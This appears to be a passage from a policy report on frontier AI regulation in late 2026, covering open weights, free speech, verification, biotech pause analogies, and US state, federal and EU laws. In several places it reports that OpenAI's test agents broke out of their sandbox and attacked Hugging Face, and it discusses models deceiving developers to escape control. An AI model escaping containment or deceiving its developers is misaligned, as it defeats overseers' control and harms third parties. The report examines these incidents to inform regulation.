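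The usual reply is that criminals and hostile governments can also download an open model. a16z answers that powerful open models are already available abroad, so American limits would slow American developers while "bad guys" ignored the limits. The strength of this answer depends on how much more capable the new model is than those already available. Withholding an American model achieves little if criminals can already download a foreign one that is just as good at finding security flaws, but publishing a much better one gives them an ability they did not have.

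thezvi describes a conflict that careful drafting cannot remove. No bill can let people publish any open model they like, whatever the government learns about it, and also deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. One early critic of the FRONTIER Act conceded that the bill would not end open publication, but still objected that the regulator could later move its thresholds. Congress could meet that objection by fixing the thresholds in the statute, though they would then go out of date faster.

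### Freedom of inquiry

A duty not to publish also raises a constitutional question in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how courts might apply it to AI. They call both licensing and secrecy for dangerous research sound policies, which gives their doubts about whether the secrecy could survive in court more weight than an opponent's would have.

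The leading case on whether code is speech began in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The US government treated encryption as a weapon and told him he needed a licence. A federal court found that the program was speech because Bernstein was using it to communicate ideas to other researchers. An appeals court later declined to extend the same protection to object code, the compiled version of a program that a computer runs.

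Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. Engineers write training algorithms in a readable programming language and discuss them with one another, so the First Amendment probably protects those algorithms. Weights are more like object code, because they are a vast set of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads them as an argument. These conclusions are predictions, since the Bernstein rulings do not bind other courts and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

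A government that classified AI research as secret would face the rule against prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the US government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

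The judge in the hydrogen bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but officials trying to suppress an AI paper would need hard evidence that the paper itself could lead to a disaster. The July attack on Hugging Face would be weak evidence for this, because it came from agents in a test, not from someone using a published paper.

Licensing has a better chance because it sets a procedure for approval instead of banning publication. If a court treated a licence to release a model as a restraint on speech, Mark and Scher expect it to require four safeguards:

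1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The company can appeal to a court.
4. The government must justify a refusal.

Courts would probably review a rule about how a laboratory secures its computers less strictly than one about what a model may say. The government would probably have to show that a rule to stop models from explaining how to make biological weapons is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, and it did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find biological weapons a more convincing reason for limits than the loss of control over AI, which may seem too abstract.

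| Control | Would it probably survive in court? |
|---|---|
| Limits on buying or using chips | Yes, because hardware is not speech |
| Rules on isolating agents during tests | Yes, because they regulate conduct |
| A licence to release a model or its weights | Probably, with the four safeguards |
| A ban on all frontier development | Uncertain |
| Secrecy orders on research papers | Probably not, without hard evidence of disaster |

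Reporting duties raise a different problem because they force a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A law requiring AI companies to report facts about tests and incidents would be easier to defend in court than one requiring them to give opinions.

The June order against Anthropic had few of the safeguards that Mark and Scher describe. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the order a prior restraint or licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary, although its writer thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through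 a fair process set by statute.

A few weeks before, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to an earlier Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Officials had no specific legal power to block the model and had stated no threshold for blocking one. In 2026 the alternative to a licensing statute was control by letter and private request, though opponents of such a statute often assume that the alternative is no control.

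American law supports Etzioni's wish to leave research alone, particularly for academics who publish their work. It gives much less support to the wider protection Ng wants for technology, because weights, chips and testing conditions are further from protected speech.

### Verification and enforcement

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI inside their borders. He doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, compares three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect dangerous work:

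- **Nuclear weapons** need large plants and rare materials. Satellites can spot the plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count the materials.
- **Biological weapons** need only a good laboratory. But companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and large trials leave traces.
- **AI** needs chips that anyone can buy and methods that researchers have published. People can copy a finished model in seconds, and from outside, a datacentre that trains one looks like a datacentre that forecasts the weather.

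If governments agreed to slow down AI research, a secretive state could cheat undetected, while open societies would have to comply in public. Koonin calls this the verification problem. It makes treaties fragile, because countries tend to keep only the promises that require little sacrifice. A country that leads in AI gains military as well as economic power. Koonin also expects doctors, farmers and teachers to oppose any long restraint, since they would lose useful tools.

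Koonin's argument is strongest for fairly small models. His example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion weights, trained on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion word fragments would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, which is below the AI Act's threshold. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find that run. A frontier run is easier to find because it needs far more chips and electricity. Inspectors would know which datacentres to visit, although they could not tell from outside what the chips were doing.

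Supporters of controls therefore propose monitoring chips and computing power instead of ideas. Mark and Scher compare chips to the fissile material in a bomb, and algorithms to nuclear science. Chips are a promising target because few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and most of the factories are in Taiwan. Governments could register large purchases, require datacentre owners to report who rents large amounts of computing power, and send inspectors to the biggest sites. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Those limits slowed the flow of chips, though smugglers got some through.

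Ideas are hard to contain. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy worked because a few physicists who feared the same enemy agreed to it. Similar secrecy would be harder in AI, because thousands of people in many countries study it and the main methods are already published.

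Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel in New York on 18 November 2026 that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another panelist, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had just proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would be exempt. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years.

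Hodak exaggerates how much monitoring such a pause would need at first. Officials would have to monitor the few places with enough chips for the largest training runs, rather than the general public. But the warning becomes more realistic the longer a pause lasts, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Officials would therefore have to lower the limit on computation and monitor more people.

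DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about a million worked answers to improve an existing open model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that this training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the models involved cost closer to $1 billion. Controls on computing power might have delayed that research, but regulators could hardly have used them to detect the final training run. Chip controls are therefore better at delaying access to an ability than at preventing it permanently.

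Rules on the pace of progress also pose a measurement problem. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure where the frontier is. He still preferred the idea of pacing development to the idea of pausing it.

Koonin wants frontier laboratories in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He opposes requiring approval before release, as well as rules that slow Western laboratories without slowing others. He also warns that a laboratory could move abroad to escape supervision. That threat is limited because the laboratory would have to find enough chips, electricity and staff there.

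The difficulty of verifying compliance is a strong objection to a worldwide ban but a weak one to rules on how American laboratories isolate their agents, because regulators know where those laboratories are and can ask to see their records.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment.

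In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, with the support of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. No government ordered the pause, but nobody is known to have broken it.

The general pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed rules in June 1976. Researchers had to use secure laboratories for riskier work, and some experiments also required weakened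 bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The rules bound scientists funded by the NIH but not companies, though most companies said they would comply.

The pause delayed research only slightly, but the rules that followed delayed it more. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to use a laboratory with the highest level of containment. A rival group that included the start-up Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which was subject to looser rules, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. Some projects lost months or longer, but the biotechnology industry still grew quickly. The NIH relaxed most of the rules by the early 1980s, after years of experiments had caused no known outbreak. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see it as a mistake.

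This history counts against the view that limits on basic research must cripple a science. But it supports the sceptics in one respect, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than many biologists had feared. They could not have known that in 1974, and they found out by doing the experiments under containment.

Berg's pause most closely resembles proposals for a short AI pause with a specific task. His group stopped work until scientists could agree on precautions, and the work resumed once they had. Amodei's proposed wait has a similar purpose, but Hendrycks's pause has no fixed end.

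The biologists' success is hard to repeat in AI for two reasons. In 1974 they were a small, publicly funded community with almost nothing to sell, whereas frontier AI laboratories compete for customers and investors. The biologists also developed bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable precaution, and OpenAI's agents have already got out of their sandbox.

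### Limits on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious so scientists can learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered a bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers around the world voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year.

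On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories, the US government halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such experiments one at a time before funding them.

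The rules have changed repeatedly since then. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. His order paused federally funded research that officials considered dangerous, pending a new policy, but officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing one. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

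Nobody has a good estimate of the total losses from the pause. It delayed work that might have helped with vaccines and treatments, including attempts to make MERS infect mice for drug tests. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because nobody can count the accidents the pause prevented.

Officials also struggled to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of bat coronaviruses. Critics have disputed that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic. The NIH says the viruses studied under the grant were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

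AI regulators would have to judge before a training run whether the model might gain a dangerous ability, just as officials had to predict what an altered virus would do. They would have one advantage, because a developer can test a model several times during training and stop if it finds something alarming, whereas a biologist who makes a more contagious virus has already created the danger by the time a test reveals it.

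The comparison between virology and AI is weakest on enforcement. The American government restricted this virology research by withholding money, which worked because most virologists depend on public grants. This also avoided most of the free-speech problem, since the government has wide freedom to choose which experiments it funds. But the 2014 pause did not cover privately funded laboratories or foreign ones that took no American money. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so Congress would have to pass a law to gain comparable power over them.

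## Laws on AI development and on AI use

By early December 2026, three US states and the European Union had put legal duties on companies that build frontier models, but Congress had not. The American debate over these duties began with a California bill that failed.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. It covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered companies that adapted such a model, if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The duties came in stages:

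1. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely.
2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not go ahead.
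3. From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Ng and LeCun objected that the bill regulated technology instead of applications. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Ng was right that the bill regulated development, regardless of what a model was for. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether harm arises only in use, as he assumed.

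The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, warned that the law would harm academic research. Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that companies would stop publishing weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with their models. Students and university researchers need those weights because they cannot afford to train large models themselves.

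Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, replied that nearly all academic research fell below the bill's cost threshold. He was right about the bill's direct duties, because university laboratories do not spend $100 million on a training run. But Li also worried about an indirect effect. If Meta had stopped publishing weights because of the bill, a doctoral student could have lost her research material even though the law did not apply to her. The final text reduced that risk by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care that other people could not use its model to cause a disaster, which is hard to do once the weights are public. The bill never took effect, so it is not known how Meta would have responded.

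Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for two main reasons. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would work in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. This second reason is close to the claim that laws should regulate applications and not research. The first reason conflicts with that claim, because a law that also covered small but dangerous models would regulate more development. Newsom still wanted some regulation of development, and he said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

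### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of how a model will be used, so both objections in his veto message apply to it. The main difference is that its duties are much lighter. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and it requires neither a shutdown capability nor an outside audit. Most of its duties concern disclosure. After the veto, Newsom had set up a panel, co-led by Li, that recommended disclosure requirements.

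New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much the same structure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported in June that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign the Illinois bill soon. By late July, the sponsors of a federal bill had listed SB 315 among existing state statutes, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

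The three laws cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and place heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws. These larger developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, guard their models' weights, and decide whether to use or release a model. All covered developers must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents.

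The laws differ in some details. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires an outside audit. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, but the other two states can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Some of these duties begin before release. If a large company trains a frontier model and uses it only to write its own software, it does not have to publish a release report. However, its framework must cover that internal use, and SB 53 requires it to send California officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks involved. None of the three laws requires the company to get permission before training. The company also has considerable freedom over what its framework contains, so it is more likely to break the law by ignoring its framework than by writing an undemanding one.

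OpenAI could have argued that the reporting duties did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The attack injured nobody, and METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

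These laws pose little risk to universities for now. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption, but its compute threshold has the same effect in practice, since a run of 10^26 operations cost very roughly $100 million at 2024 prices. Its revenue threshold would not protect a rich university such as Stanford, which takes in billions of dollars a year. If chips become cheap enough for universities to train models of that size, an explicit exemption will matter more.

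### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado tried regulating applications, as defenders of the applications claim recommend. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those that used them also had to assess their effects. These requirements did not depend on how much computation went into a model.

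The law never took effect in that form. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and legislators replaced the law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law is based on notifying people about the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

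Colorado's experience suggests that businesses may oppose an AI law even if it does not regulate development. Hammond's point about scope may explain part of the resistance, because Colorado's law affected far more businesses than SB 53 does. The strictness of the requirements also matters. SB 1047 would have imposed heavy requirements on development and failed, SB 53 imposed light ones and passed, and Colorado's law on uses survived only after legislators eased its requirements.

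But business opposition does not always succeed. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and its governor signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the dispute.

### The EU's duties on model providers

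The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, was mainly a law on uses. It would have banned a few uses and put strict duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted duties on the companies that build such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, arguing in a joint paper of November 2023 that the risks lay in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed codes of conduct for the makers of models instead. They mostly lost that argument, and the final Act regulates both uses of AI and general-purpose models.

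The duties on models come in two levels. Every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for obeying copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The maker of a model with systemic risk must also run tests that include attacks on the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

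These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but it is less clear when they begin for a particular model. They fall on companies that place models on the market, and the Act's research exemptions cover much of the earlier work. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they can learn this before training ends. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main pretraining run. A company that intends to sell a very large model in Europe therefore has to start preparing during training.

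### The White House and the states

The US federal government spent most of 2026 trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the objection of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that "an executive order can't block states". An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. The administration needed preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same matter, and only Congress could provide most of what it wanted.

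On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. This was one of seven priorities, along with protecting children and preventing censorship, according to *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* by the law firm Manatt. Manatt read the framework as favoring light regulation of both development and deployment. The framework therefore did not follow Etzioni's proposal to regulate applications and leave research free.

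The administration had already opposed a Utah bill on AI development. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill, which used the 10^26 threshold and would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

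In early June, the president signed another executive order, which set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. Developers could share a model with the government so that officials could check it for dangers to national security and computer networks. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its newest models. After that, a developer that declined a review could reasonably wonder whether a compulsory order would follow.

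### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the clearest attempt to write the distinction between development and use into American law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill.

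Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated the use of AI and applied their general laws to it. The section was much narrower than a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That ban would also have stopped many state rules on AI use.

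Section 121 would have stopped only states from regulating AI development. Other sections gave that job to the federal government, so the bill did not limit regulation to AI applications, although Section 121 looks that way when read alone. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks that covered internal use, report incidents, and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper points out that these duties would also have lapsed after three years. Unless Congress acted, both the federal duties and the bar on state laws would then have ended, and states could have regulated development again.

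The draft treated basic research as something to fund. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have made the National AI Research Resource permanent in law. This programme gives researchers data and computing power they could not otherwise afford, the kind of help Li had long asked for. The draft would also have created prizes for work on problems such as understanding how models reach their answers. A legislature can thus support academic research while regulating frontier training, and the draft did so without having to define research.

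It did have to separate development from use, which is difficult. Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of state chatbot laws. A rule about how a company offers its chatbot to the public would probably survive, but a rule requiring changes to how the company trains or tests it might not. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide could be either, since the company may be able to comply only by training the model differently. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that the bar would have covered a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

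On 16 June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would exploit this uncertainty by using the provision to attack state laws in court. Critics also said that the draft took away the states' power over the stage that matters most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Industry groups answered that a company cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but that figure depends on his assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

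### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, because up to eight House committees would have had to consider the whole draft. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, one of the bill's supporters, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

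As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the computation used in the original training run, later training and major modifications. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has all the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
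| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report every three months on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed auditor, with a report at least every six months |

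The bill has no exemption for universities, but few could come near its thresholds. The spending test protects a rich university better than a revenue test alone would. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which partly answers the critic who feared that a regulator would later extend the law to smaller developers.

Several of these duties apply to models that no customer has used. A large developer could not develop a frontier model without registering. The definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" of a model and does not require anyone to be hurt, so it would probably have covered the July attack. The 72 hours would have started once OpenAI had good reason to believe such an incident had occurred. The warning signs in late May and early July might have counted, in which case officials could have heard about the problem before the agents attacked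 Hugging Face.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If the secretary of commerce found that a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its development, release or internal use. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only after a new finding. SB 1047 did not give any official such direct power to stop a training run.

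The order would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. These rules supply much of what the June order against Anthropic lacked. However, until the order became final, a court could review it only on constitutional grounds, and a government might avoid the procedure by giving another reason for its action, such as export control. An order would also be less effective against published weights, because it would bind the developer and people who knowingly act with the developer, but not a stranger who runs a downloaded copy.

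As introduced, the bill limits the states less than the June draft did. It bars them from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. It has no three-year limit. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but its wording on incident reports goes further because it mentions "an AI model" without any compute threshold. It could therefore stop a state from requiring reports from smaller developers, who would not have to report under the federal bill either.

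A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would attach duties to AI systems in commercial use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on the same day. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that companies offer to others, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Read literally, the bill would not have covered that breach, even though the breach prompted much of the interest in it.

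### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Obernolte told an audience that month he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill. It included "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Illinois could probably keep its audits, though somebody would have to decide which of two different laws is stronger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. These requirements would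 apply to AI research inside companies, even if the research never led to a product.

Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and on 1 December she still did not have Obernolte's agreement to these changes. If Congress does not pass her bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some progress but doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

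Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act fits the claim that governments should regulate AI applications but not basic research. Both protect developers from some state laws but give them federal duties in exchange, and the November version would protect them from fewer state laws. The White House came closer to leaving development alone, but it also opposed state laws on uses. Among the states, Colorado came closest to the claim, since its new law regulates uses and mostly leaves development alone. Even SB 53, the lightest of the state laws on frontier models, regulates companies before they release a model, although it leaves nearly all academic research untouched. The table compares what the main measures apply to.

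| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it attaches to | Do duties begin before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, before training |
| SB 53, California | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes |
| RAISE Act, New York | Enacted | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes |
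| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted | Much the same as SB 53, with outside audits | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 rewrite | Enacted | Uses of AI in important decisions about people | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act, duties on models | In force | General-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Some, for the largest models |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, later split up | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; bars state laws on development | Yes |
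| FRONTIER Act | Not passed, being rewritten | Developers, by computation, revenue and spending | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Costly AI systems that companies offer to others | Mostly no |

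## Near-term concerns and superintelligence risk

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on how many casualties or how much damage a model threatens to cause, so its sponsors sorted AI's dangers by size. People who hold the superintelligence claim usually sort them by the system that causes them, separating near-term concerns such as bias, fraud, job loss and cyberattack from the dangers of superintelligence. The two methods classify some important cases differently. For example, a terrorist who used an ordinary chatbot to help start an epidemic could kill thousands of people, but the second method would count this as a near-term concern.

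### Four questions behind two words

Researchers who study AI's effects on society often divide their field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions in use and found that they mixed four questions:

1. Capability: does the problem come from present systems or from much more advanced ones?
2. Duration: are the effects immediate, or do they reach far into the future?
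3. Certainty: how well do people understand the problem, and how much of it is speculation?
4. Severity, which they call extremity: how many people would it hurt, and how badly?

Each question has a range of possible answers, and writers often switch between questions without noticing. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, with far more advanced AI. By these definitions, job loss could be both. The Obama administration's 2016 report treated long-term concerns and concerns about AGI as the same thing.

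Such switching can make people talk past each other. In 2016 Etzioni tried to rebut Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. Etzioni cited a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the danger is and whether anyone can usefully work on it today, neither of which could be settled by a survey about arrival dates.

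### Five cases

The table places five dangers on all four questions. The placements are rough, and several are open to dispute.

| Case | Capability needed | How long the effects last | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Present systems | Years, sometimes generations | High | Serious for those refused, rarely fatal |
| Mass job loss | Between present systems and AGI | Years or decades | Middling, since nobody knows how many jobs will go | Large, because it could affect millions |
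| AI-run cyberattack | Present systems | Usually days or months | High for break-ins, lower for disasters | From a nuisance to many deaths |
| Help with biological weapons | Present systems or somewhat better ones | Years for a society, permanent for the dead | Low to middling | Up to millions of deaths or more |
| Loss of control to a superintelligence | Far beyond present systems | Permanent | Low | Up to extinction |

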